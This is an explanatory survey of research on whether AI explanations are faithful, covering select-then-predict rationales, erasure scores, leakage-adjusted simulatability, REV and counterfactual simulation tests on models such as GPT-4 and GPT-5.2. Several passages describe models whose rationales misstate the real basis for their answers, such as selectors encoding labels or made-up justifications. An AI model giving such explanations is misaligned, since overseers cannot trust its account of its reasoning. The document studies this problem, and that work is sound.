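### When the selector has already decided

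A selector can also mislead without using a code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the training data links "Iran" with negative reviews even more strongly than "disappointed", and the selector has learned to imitate human highlights, where people would avoid giving a country as a reason. The selector may classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but pass "disappointed" to the predictor. If it selects "disappointed" only after classifying a review as negative, the word is strong evidence for the predictor that the label is negative. The rationale accurately shows what the predictor read, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive.

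Zheng and colleagues construct a system of this kind. A black-box classifier reads the full text and predicts a sentiment. A selector then picks the three most positive words if the prediction is positive, or the three most negative if it is negative, and a predictor learns to recover the sentiment from those words. Researchers could then train a single network to imitate the classifier and selector together, and the result would look like any other select-then-predict model. Its rationales would seem sensible even though its decisions would be as opaque as the black box's.

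Jacovi and Goldberg trace these failures to social attribution, the intentions that people read into behaviour, as when they say that a person drank the water because she was thirsty. People also read intentions into highlights. They may take a highlight as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything that informed it, or as evidence, chosen afterwards to support the decision. A select-then-predict model presents its highlights as summaries, but its selector learns from the labels and so can make the decision first. The model therefore guarantees neither reading. Jacovi and Goldberg think a true summariser with no access to the task would solve this, but say that no existing model has one.

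Jacovi and Goldberg's own proposal, "predict-select-verify", explicitly treats the rationale as evidence for the prediction. A model predicts from the whole text, a selector then picks out words, and the same model has to give the same prediction from those words alone. The selector cannot influence the decision, because the model has already made it. Accuracy doesn't suffer either, whereas select-then-predict models nearly always made more errors than comparable models that read everything. However, the guarantee is much weaker. It is only that the highlighted words are enough to produce the prediction, which is close to sufficiency, and the counting model that gave the same answer from a single 8 would pass. The model also still has to read fragments. Jacovi and Goldberg prepare it by training on randomly highlighted texts, but Zheng and colleagues still object that the inputs are out-of-distribution,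 and they want the rationale to come before the prediction.

Zheng and colleagues argue that these models leave the selector unexplained. They trained Lei and colleagues' REINFORCE system and Bastings and colleagues' system with differentiable masks on film review sentences with five sentiment classes, then replaced one word at a time with a near-synonym, such as "piece" with "slice". When people checked 100 of the replacements, 91 kept the same sentiment, and in all 91 the original rationale was still adequate. Among cases where the predicted class stayed the same, the selection changed in 33.5% for the differentiable masks and 22.6% for the REINFORCE system. With the differentiable masks, over 70% of the changes were to words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away.

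They also showed graduate students who knew machine learning ten of the model's real decisions, then asked them to tell which selection came from the sentence before a replacement and which came from the sentence after it. The students got 45 of 80 pairs right, about what guessing would give.

These results are good evidence that people can't predict what the selector will do, but weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because a selection can change for a legitimate reason, such as two words supporting the same verdict. The experiment also didn't test whether the predictor used the words it received, which is the only thing that Jain and colleagues guaranteed. The rationale shows what the final classifier read, but finding out why the system called a review negative also requires testing the selector, by changing words outside the rationale and running the whole system again.

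### The same design in language models

Language models that write out their reasoning raise a similar problem, because the model that produces the answer can read both the reasoning and the original question. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) restricts what the model can see at each step. Given the question "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?", the model first writes sub-questions about when each band formed. It answers each one in a separate context that doesn't contain the original question, then reads the original question with the sub-questions and their answers and chooses an option. The paper compares this method with an ordinary chain of thought and with a version that writes the same sub-questions and answers in one context.

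They used a single model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and 1,200 questions from four datasets.

| Measure (%) | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed after a mistake was added to the reasoning | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Fall in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

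Answering the sub-questions in separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points compared with a chain of thought, though accuracy stayed above the 79.7% for answering directly after worked examples. Writing sub-questions made the answer depend more on the written reasoning, even in one context. It did not by itself protect the model from the user's suggestion, which the researchers never saw the model mention in its reasoning. Only separate contexts gave some protection, and it was incomplete. The steps that write the sub-questions and choose the final answer both still read the suggestion, much as a selector reads the whole text.

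When a conventional program computes the answer from the model's written reasoning, the model cannot depart from that reasoning in the last step. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a language model translate each question into a chain of symbolic steps, such as Python code, which a deterministic solver ran to get the answer. Their system was more accurate than a standard chain of thought on nine of ten benchmarks, with relative gains from 3.4% on planning to 21.4% on relational inference. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) similarly found that, on mathematical and logical problems, models did much better on average when a solver executed their formal plans than when they worked through the plans in text.

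A solver also removes the risk of a hidden code, because its rules are fixed and it cannot have learned during training that a comma means "yes". The translation step is still open to the other objection, since a language model could choose an answer first and then write a program that produces it. *Logic-LM* (2023), a similar system for logic problems, has a different condition on its guarantee: the model must have formulated the problem correctly.

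Later work has concentrated on that condition. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) lists drawbacks of translating problems for a solver. Suppose a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry reads *Walden*. Harry therefore gains knowledge, but the solver answers "uncertain" because the translation left out that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. Small translation mistakes can also ruin the result. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a common workaround of translating the problem several times and taking the solvers' most frequent answer. The reasons for the final answer are then spread over several programs, which may disagree.

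Two systems check the translation itself. *VeriTrans* (2026) translates ordinary language into propositional logic for a solver and adds a round-trip check on the result. *VeryTrace* (2026) uses a model to translate an existing chain of thought into a formal program. A language model then scores the translation's faithfulness from 1 to 10, regardless of whether the original reasoning was correct. "Faithfulness" here means that the program matches the written chain, so a chain that misreports how the model reached its answer could still get a perfect score.

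## Why can erasure scores not be applied directly to free-text rationales?

To compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency, a researcher deletes the rationale from the input or keeps only the rationale, so the rationale has to be part of the input. A free-text rationale usually isn't. In the CoS-E question about eating a hamburger with friends, a researcher could delete "hamburger with friends". But the explanatory part of the rationale, "indicates a good time", isn't in the question, so no deletion can test whether the model relied on it. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* that word scores make it easy to build a shortened input because they belong to particular input words, while a sentence of explanation has no such link to the input.

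Sufficiency is also hard to measure. One could give the model the explanation in place of the input, but a classifier trained on pairs of sentences has not learned to label an explanation on its own. Such an input is even further from its training data than a review with words removed.

### Overlap with human text

Early papers avoided the problem by comparing the model's explanation with a person's, usually with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The explanations from Camburu and colleagues' first e-SNLI network scored 22.40, although only about a third of them were correct. One person's explanations scored almost the same, 22.51, against two other people's. Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable for the task. Rajani and colleagues' generated explanations, by contrast, reached a BLEU of only 4.1 but raised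 a classifier's accuracy by almost nine points.

A question can have many good explanations, and the score rewards only those that resemble the reference. A more serious problem is that human rationales justify the correct label, whatever the model answered. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that if the correct answer is A and the model answers B, BLEU favours an explanation for A. Suppose a model answers the hamburger question with "indigestion". It would get a perfect score for copying the human rationale about a good time, which contradicts its answer, and a score close to zero for writing that greasy food upsets the stomach, which at least supports it.

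e-SNLI provides a similar example. The premise describes three young men in hoods facing a camera, and the hypothesis is that three people in hoods pose for a picture. The correct label is entailment, but Camburu and colleagues' network answered "neutral" and explained that being in the middle of a street doesn't mean the men are posing for a picture. The explanation doesn't mention the camera, which the network may well have overlooked. Human explanations for "entailment" couldn't show what the network overlooked, but BLEU would compare the network's explanation with them.

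### One model or two, before or after the label

The possible tests depend on how a model's rationale relates to its prediction. Hase and colleagues sorted models that write rationales by whether one model or two produce the label and the explanation, and by whether the explanation is conditioned on the label. Later tests use the same four arrangements and often the same abbreviations: MT for "multi-task", ST for "serial-task", RE for "reasoning" and RA for "rationalizing".

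| | Explanation written without the label | Explanation written with the label |
|---|---|---|
| One model | MT-RE: the model predicts a label and, separately, writes an explanation from the input | MT-RA: the model predicts a label and explains it |
| Two models | ST-RE: the first model writes an explanation; the second reads it with the input and predicts a label | ST-RA: the first model writes an explanation for every possible label; the second chooses among the labels |

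Camburu and colleagues' first network was an MT-RA model, and the system that Rajani and colleagues built was an ST-RE model. ST-RA is the least obvious of the four. For the hamburger question, the first model writes one case for "have fun", one for "tasty" and one for "indigestion". The second model scores each option $y_j$ together with its explanation $\hat e_j$ and picks

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y_j}\; p(y_j\mid x,\hat e_j).$$

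The explanation for the winning option becomes the rationale.

Only the two-model arrangements let a researcher delete the explanation and see whether the label changes. This makes them look more faithful, and Camburu and colleagues hoped that a network which explained first would be right for the right reasons, but *NILE* gives a reason for doubt. The first model has to work out the correct label before it can explain it, and human explanations take different forms for different labels ("Just because… doesn't mean…" usually signals "neutral"), so the second model only has to recognise the form. Camburu and colleagues found that a classifier could recover the label from a human explanation alone 96.83% of the time. Select-then-predict models have the same weakness, because the selector may already have determined the label. When Atanasova and colleagues applied their tests to all four arrangements,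 none was consistently the most faithful.

*NILE* applies erasure to written explanations. Its system writes an explanation for each of the three labels and passes them to a classifier along with the premise and hypothesis. The table gives the classifier's accuracy (%) on SNLI. For the last column, the researchers replaced each explanation with a random one written for the same label but a different sentence pair.

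| Version of the classifier | Pair and explanations | Pair only | Explanations only | Pair and random explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all three explanations as one text | 91.7 | 91.2 | 72.9 | 88.5 |
| Scores each explanation separately | 91.6 | 33.8 | 69.4 | 88.1 |
| Same, with mismatched explanations in training | 91.3 | 33.8 | 46.1 | 35.3 |

Erasure correctly shows that the first version hardly needed the explanations, but it is misleading about the second. The second version's accuracy drops to chance without explanations and is 69.4% with explanations alone, so they seem both comprehensive and fairly sufficient. But the drop to chance is a result of the design, because without explanations the classifier has the same input for all three labels. Replacing the explanations with random ones lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points, so the classifier was mostly using their form and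 ignoring their content. The third version learned during training to prefer the right explanation to others of the same form, and its accuracy fell sharply with random explanations, as it should. Yet its explanations score worse on sufficiency than the second version's.

### A good rationale that is not enough alone

Wiegreffe and colleagues questioned whether sufficiency is a fair requirement for written rationales. They trained copies of T5, a language model that turns one text into another, to predict the label from the input, from a human rationale, or from both. The copies trained on CoS-E always saw the answer options too.

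| Dataset | Input only (%) | Human rationale only (%) | Both (%) | Gain from adding the input to the rationale (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.95 | 97.67 | 98.72 | 1.05 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 69.16 | 84.84 | 90.42 | 5.58 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 61.75 | 68.63 | 80.84 | 12.21 |

If the rationales were sufficient, adding the input would not improve performance. On CoS-E it improved performance considerably, and the hamburger question shows why. A model that sees only "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" and the three options has to guess the question. "Have fun" fits a good time, but "tasty" fits a hamburger. The question settles it by asking what people are *trying to do*. The rationale's writer could take the question for granted, as people normally do when they explain something, but this would lower the rationale's sufficiency score.

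The gain on e-SNLI is small because Camburu and colleagues asked for explanations that made sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women" rather than "It cannot be inferred they are women." Even so, some explanations need the sentence pair. For example, "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". Wiegreffe and colleagues add that predicting an answer without seeing the question is no more natural when the rationales are self-contained.

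The 12.21 points for CoS-E v1.11 are weaker evidence because, according to Hase and colleagues, about 20% of the explanations in that version come from a small set of duplicates unrelated to the question. A model given one of these needs the question because the rationale is bad. Version 1.0 has better explanations, so 5.58 is the fairer estimate of how much the question adds to a good rationale. Rajani and colleagues found a similar gap with a different model, which got 84.5% from the written explanations alone and 89.8% with the question. People who saw only the explanations chose the right answer 52% of the time, so whether a rationale is sufficient also depends on the reader.

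These results count against pipelines, which are select-then-predict models with written rationales. On CoS-E v1.0, a T5 pipeline with generated rationales scored 53.47%, while a joint model, a single T5 that writes a label and then a rationale, scored 64.84%. The joint model is an MT-RA model, and its developers had warned that it might make up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

### Two tests of association

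A researcher can still change the input and observe the output, which *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) describes as the common way of testing written explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues checked whether the joint model's label and rationale responded alike. They measured the accuracy of the labels and the quality of the rationales, defining quality as the accuracy of the T5 copy that reads the input and the rationale minus the accuracy of the copy that reads only the input. This score is a version of simulatability, which measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's output, except that here the observer predicts the correct label.

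The first test, **robustness equivalence**, adds random noise to the vectors representing the input words. If a level of noise destroys the label but not the rationale, or the rationale but not the label, the two cannot be strongly associated. With the noise variance at 10, the joint model still answered the hamburger question with "have fun" and explained that "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". At 20 it gave no usable answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". The pattern held across CoS-E v1.0, where label accuracy fell most steeply between variances of 15 and 20 and rationale quality was lowest at 20. Wiegreffe and colleagues drew the same conclusion from the other two datasets.

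This test is fairly easy to pass. The joint model produces its label and rationale as one string, so noise that stops it from writing sentences will ruin both, whether or not they are related. This accounts for some of the fall in accuracy, because the researchers counted a label as wrong whenever the model left out the marker between label and rationale.

The second test, **feature importance agreement**, asks whether the same input words matter to both outputs. It has three steps:

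1. Score each input word by the gradient method, once for the label and once for the rationale. With $\ell^{(k)}$ for the model's score for the $k$-th piece of its output, the importance of word $i$ splits into

$$a(x_i)=\sum_{k\in\text{label}}a(x_i;\ell^{(k)})+\sum_{k\in\text{rationale}}a(x_i;\ell^{(k)}).$$

2. Mask the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that matter most to one output and retrain the model, as in ROAR.
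3. Measure the damage to the *other* output, and compare it with the damage from masking random words.

Masking the words that mattered to the rationale lowered label accuracy more than random masking did, though less than masking the words that mattered to the label. Masking the latter also made the rationales worse than random masking did. Both results held on all three datasets. However, the words that mattered to the label and to the rationale matched only loosely. For the hamburger question, the label depended heavily on the option "have fun", while the rationale depended more evenly on the whole input, with peaks at words such as "trying". The test was also easy to pass, since Wiegreffe and colleagues would have accepted a clear difference from random masking in just one direction.

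Both tests depend on the quality score, which Chan, Nie and colleagues later criticised in *FRAME* (2022). They scored "rationales" that only repeated the model's answer. Such rationales are equally informative about right and wrong answers, but their scores differed by 20 to 28 points between the two, depending on the dataset. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can mean either a poor rationale or a poor prediction. They used correct labels, against Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, because under heavy noise the model often made no recognisable prediction to compare with.

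Wiegreffe and colleagues call the properties they tested necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. If a rationale describes how the model reached its label, the rationale and label should depend on much the same input, so a model that failed the tests would have unfaithful rationales. But a model could also pass by inventing a justification for whatever label it had just produced, because the joint model writes its label first and can read it while writing the rationale.

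Agreement on which words matter doesn't rule this out either. In SNLI, the word "sleeping" occurs mostly in hypotheses that contradict their premises. Suppose the premise is that a man is walking his dog and the hypothesis is that he is sleeping. A model might answer "contradiction" because of that one word, then explain that nobody can sleep and walk a dog at the same time. Masking "sleeping" would damage both outputs, as the test requires, but the explanation describes a comparison of two sentences that the model never made. Models can get labels this way. When Camburu and colleagues trained networks on the hypothesis alone, the networks got 66 of 100 labels right but only about 7 of 100 explanations.

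## Does a good explanation let an observer predict the model?

Simulatability tests score an explanation by how well it helps an observer predict the model's answers, usually by comparing the observer's predictions with and without the explanation. Suppose a model answers "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping" but says its reason is that the man is walking a dog. When the premise is that a man is snoring in bed and the hypothesis is that he is sleeping, an observer who believes the explanation will expect "entailment", but the model will answer "contradiction" again.

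Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, proposed forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input with the model's output and explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested people on both, and knew of no earlier work that had measured counterfactual simulation. They contrasted counterfactual simulation with erasure scores, which are based on a prior assumption about how a model should react when a word is removed. Work on free-text rationales started with forward simulation.

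### Separating help from leakage

The obvious score for forward simulation is the observer's accuracy when given the explanation, but this can be high even when the explanation is poor. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase and colleagues give two reasons. The observer may be able to guess the output from the input alone, or the explanation may give the answer away, which is label leakage. One of their models was asked where John, who found his old water hose near his car, had found it. It chose "garage" and explained that "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses." The explanation is false, but an observer can still tell from it which answer the model chose.

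A good explanation can leak the label, since a good reason for an answer usually points to it. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI and 85% of those in CoS-E leak it. Their leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score is meant to measure what an explanation contributes besides the answer. They train a T5 model as the observer, or simulator, to predict the outputs of the model under test. During training they sometimes hide the input or the explanation at random, so that the simulator learns to predict from each alone as well as from both.

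Write $x_i$ for an input, $\hat e_i$ for the explanation and $\hat y_i$ for the model's output. The expression $\mathbb 1[\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i]$ is 1 if the simulator predicts $\hat y_i$ correctly from the input and the explanation, and 0 if not. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each item, subtract the simulator's result without the explanation from its result with it:
$$d_i=\mathbb 1[\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbb 1[\hat y_i\mid x_i].$$
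This is 1 if the explanation corrects a wrong guess, −1 if it spoils a right one, and 0 otherwise.
2. Have the simulator predict the output from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the item counts as leaking.
3. Average $d_i$ over the $n_0$ non-leaking items and over the $n_1$ leaking items separately:
$$\text{LAS}_0=\frac1{n_0}\sum_{i\,\text{non-leaking}}d_i,\qquad \text{LAS}_1=\frac1{n_1}\sum_{i\,\text{leaking}}d_i.$$
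4. Take the plain average of the two, so that the larger group does not dominate:
$$\text{LAS}=\tfrac12(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1).$$

In one CoS-E item that scored −1, the question is when people buy more products, and the answer is "economic boom". The worker's explanation was "being able to use", the text of a wrong option. The simulator answered correctly from the question alone but incorrectly when it was also given the explanation.

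The adjustment can reverse a verdict, as in this invented test of 100 items:

| Group (invented example) | Items | Right with explanation | Right without | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 80 | 72 | +0.10 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 8 | 12 | −0.20 |
| All items | 100 | 88 | 84 | +0.04 |

The raw gain is +0.04, so the explanations seem to help a little. But they help the observer when they give away the answer (+0.10) and mislead it when they don't (−0.20). LAS gives the two groups equal weight, so each non-leaking item counts four times as much as a leaking one, and the score is (0.10 − 0.20) / 2 = −0.05.

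### What LAS found

Hase and colleagues scored human explanations and T5 versions of their four arrangements. Each arrangement uses one model (MT) or two (ST) and generates the explanation without the label (RE) or with it (RA). The table gives LAS in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, and the simulator's accuracy when given both the input and the explanation.

| Source of explanations | LAS, CommonsenseQA | LAS, SNLI | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA (%) | Accuracy, SNLI (%) |
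|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 90.11 | 98.36 |
| ST-RA | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 88.53 | 99.84 |
| ST-RE | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 82.21 | 93.87 |
| MT-RA | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 92.31 | 99.97 |
| MT-RE | −7.07 ± 3.59 | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 81.05 | 93.72 |

MT-RA beat human explanations on both datasets when judged by accuracy alone. Its LAS score was level with theirs on SNLI but well below on CommonsenseQA, where about 86% of its explanations leaked. ST-RA came close to the human scores on both datasets. MT-RE did badly because its non-leaking explanations misled the simulator.

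LAS did not correlate with BLEU, which measures word overlap with human explanations. On SNLI, the four arrangements had BLEU scores between 19.4 and 20.9, while their LAS scores differed by more than 22 points.

To check the T5 simulator, three of the researchers did its task on 600 items. They agreed with it fairly well on which explanations leaked (a rank correlation of 0.53) and less well on the item scores of −1, 0 or 1 (0.29). Of the 159 items where the explanation helped T5, it helped the researchers on only 50. They also judged that 87 of the 214 explanations T5 had classified as non-leaking did leak. These errors matter because the non-leaking group supplies half of the final score.

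Crowd workers also rated explanations from all five sources on a five-point scale, but their ratings didn't follow LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could get the answer from the explanation alone, so people seem to have liked explanations that revealed the answer.

### Objections to LAS

LAS weights leaking and non-leaking explanations equally, so if 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half of the score. In SNLI's test set of 9,824 pairs, that is roughly 300 items. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks and can be misleadingly high when all but one do. Suppose 99 of 100 explanations leak and improve the simulator's accuracy by 0.10 on average. LAS is (0.10 + 1) / 2 = 0.55 if the last explanation corrects a wrong guess, and −0.45 if it makes a correct guess wrong.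 Hase and colleagues tried replacing the two groups with up to 100 finer grades of leakage, and the scores typically moved by less than a point, but that check doesn't solve the problem when nearly all explanations leak.

The score also depends on the observer. Human explanations for SNLI scored 4.31 with a T5 simulator and −1.09 with a RoBERTa simulator. Retraining with other random seeds changed the MT-RA score on CommonsenseQA from −1.31 to 0.32 and 6.33. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, object to this dependence in principle because the same model and explanation could get two different faithfulness scores.

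They also tested LAS on deliberately bad explanations, using a version of SNLI with photographs as premises. An explanation generator given the photograph, the hypothesis and the label had a LAS of 0.047. One given only the label scored higher, at 0.068, although it wrote its explanations without using the photograph or the hypothesis.

Even a reliable LAS would measure how useful an explanation is for prediction, not how well it describes the model's reasoning. The false explanation about sleeping and walking a dog could score 1 because it would help a simulator predict "contradiction" for its sentence pair. Explanations written with knowledge of the label scored higher than those written without it, as expected if the score rewards a good case for a known answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's system that highlighted punctuation whenever it was wrong was helpful in a similar way. Researchers have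 nevertheless applied LAS to newer models. For example, *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (2024) uses it on explanations from chain-of-thought prompting.

### Taking the explanation away before the test

Pruthi and colleagues avoid leakage by showing explanations to the observer only during training. They compare the observer to an applicant who learns to predict a graduate admissions committee's decisions by studying its past ones. The applicant should learn faster if the committee gives its reasons. A reason such as "We received far too many applications" doesn't help, and neither does one that only restates the decision, because the applicant is tested on new applications that come without reasons.

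In one set of experiments, a "teacher" classifier labels film reviews and an explanation method highlights 10% of the words in each. A "student" model learns from the labels and highlights, then predicts the teacher's labels on new reviews. The score is how much the highlights improve the student's agreement with the teacher. One control used the highlights as a code, marking the first 10% of the words if the teacher's label was positive and the next 10% if it was negative. An observer who sees these highlights at test time can always tell what the label is.

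The table lists these results alongside the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the same methods. The students trained on 1,000 reviews, with a penalty for attention on words outside the highlights. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

| Highlights | Student's agreement with teacher (%) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
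|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | n/a | n/a |
| Random | 90.6 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Code for the label | 82.8 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Gradient size | 91.6 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Students did worse with the code than with no highlights, so that trick fails on this test. LIME had the best erasure scores, as it did on most of ERASER's datasets, but its highlights did not help the student. Attention highlights helped most. The attention penalty might favour them, but they also did well when students learned to predict the highlights as a second task, even with a student network that had no attention mechanism.

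These results may partly measure how well the highlights teach the task. The teacher was right on 93.5% of reviews, so a student that learned more about sentiment in general would also agree with it more often. Pruthi and colleagues raised a similar worry about people. In a small human study, they tried to control for it by choosing reviews so that the teacher got half of them wrong. Thirty crowd workers each saw 40 reviews with highlights and then predicted the teacher's labels on 20 without them. They were right 68% of the time after LIME highlights, 69% after attention highlights and 75% after random highlights, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Pruthi and colleagues report that Hase and Bansal's earlier study, which trained people on 16 or 32 examples, also found no significant differences between techniques.

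Their experiments covered only highlights and left open how to compare them with written explanations, which can carry a different amount of information. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* uses counterfactual simulation to make a version of this comparison, between word scores put into sentences and rationales that models write themselves.

### Information beyond the answer

A rationale can also leak the answer by restating the question with the answer filled in. For "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", such a rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, call this a vacuous rationale and measure how much a real rationale adds to it. They train one evaluator, $g'$, to predict the label from the vacuous rationale $b$, and another, $g$, to predict it from $b$ together with the real rationale $r$. For a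 label $y$, the score is

$$\text{REV}(x,y,r)=\log g(y\mid r,b)-\log g'(y\mid b).$$

If the label's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.8 when the evaluator also reads the rationale, REV is log 2, or about 0.69. A rationale that adds nothing scores about 0, and one that supports a different answer scores below 0.

On a set of commonsense questions, vacuous rationales got quite high LAS scores but, as intended, low REV scores. LAS scores were higher when models wrote the rationale before the label, while REV scores were higher when the label came first, in line with crowd workers' judgements of how much each rationale added. REV was also low for the human explanations in e-SNLI (0.08, against 0.79 for a commonsense dataset with better explanations), because many follow a template such as "A implies B".

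On CommonsenseQA, the average REV score was 0.92 for GPT-3's chains of thought and 0.99 for LaMDA's, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%. REV scores for right and wrong answers were also close. Most chains of thought therefore supported whatever answer the model gave.

REV is further from a test of faithfulness than LAS is. Its evaluators train on correct labels and human rationales, and never learn to predict what the tested model would do. An invented reason can add plenty of information, and REV does not check whether the reason is true. In one experiment, noise in the input made a model give wrong labels, but REV stayed high at first because the model still made up reasonable rationales for them.

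### Predicting answers to new questions

Counterfactual simulation deals with leakage more directly, since knowing a model's answer to one question is not enough to determine its answer to another. Sia and colleagues built such a test without a simulator. They combine a hypothesis, "The dog is barking at the girl", with an explanation, "The dog is an animal", to generate a new hypothesis, "The animal is barking at the girl". The explanation implies which label the model should give the new hypothesis, and the score depends on how close the model comes to that label. The score fell, as it should, on deliberately bad explanations. But the test works only for natural language inference, and the language model that rewrites the hypotheses makes mistakes.

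Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the idea to free-form explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that it isn't.

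The test starts with language models writing new questions related to the explanation. A person then decides what answer the explanation implies for each one, using common sense only where the explanation is silent. If it implies none, the question is dropped from the set $C^*$ of usable questions. With $h(x')$ for the answer the person infers and $o_{x'}$ for the model's actual answer,

$$\text{precision}=\frac1{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbb 1\big[h(x')=o_{x'}\big].$$

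A second score, generality, is one minus the average similarity between the usable questions. The explanation "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it covers more varied questions.

On yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning, precision averaged about 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-4 was 5.5 points more precise than GPT-3.5. Chains of thought, written before the answer, were no more precise overall than explanations written after it, though the researchers had expected them to be. Precision had a correlation of only 0.012 with plausibility ratings, while two people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at 0.388. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make it more predictable.

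The test can distinguish very bad explanations from ordinary ones. When the researchers made a model explain the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. It is less clear how much of the usual 80% precision is due to the explanations. An observer who saw only the first question and its answer might do nearly as well, and precision has no baseline to rule this out. A wrong prediction can also come from a factual disagreement between the observer and the model. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks and then answers that pigs can't, it may not class pigs as omnivores.

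### Gains over a baseline

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, published in February 2026, restores the baseline. A predictor model sees the original question, the answer of the model under test and a new question, and predicts the new answer. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. Since the predictor has the original answer both times, an explanation that only repeats it adds nothing. The score, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

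$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the explanations have removed 0.09 of a possible 0.30, and NSG is 30%.

The new questions come from real records rather than being written by a language model. In one task, the model reads a description of a patient (age, type of chest pain, cholesterol and so on) and predicts whether the patient has heart disease. The new question describes another patient in the dataset who differs in at most two of these features. This keeps the questions realistic and close enough to the original that the explanation should apply. The experiment used seven datasets with 1,000 pairs of questions each, 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and five predictors.

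On average, explanations from each of the 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, for an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. The results were similar when the predictors read the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations they give to users. Larger models gave better explanations within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models. Across datasets, NSG ranged from 42.8% on diabetes diagnosis to 6.0% on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

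One of those dilemmas shows how an explanation can mislead. A car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it swerved. For about 6% to 15% of the questions, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Some of the unpredictability is randomness, because a model can give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, however, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from the explanations.

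The researchers also tested whether models know something about themselves that an outsider doesn't. They replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. NSG fell in every family, by 1.7 points for Gemma 3 and as much as 4.3 for GPT-5 (from 35.9% to 31.7%). They conclude that models have privileged self-knowledge. Gemma 3 is a useful test because it writes no separate reasoning that its explanations could draw on.

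A model's own explanations have a consistent but small advantage. Explanations from another model family achieved roughly nine-tenths of their NSG, so most of the benefit comes from having any sensible reason for the answer. The remaining tenth may not come from the model's insight into a particular decision. A model that writes about heart disease reveals which symptoms it generally weights heavily, and this would help a predictor even if the model had no access to how it reached its answer.

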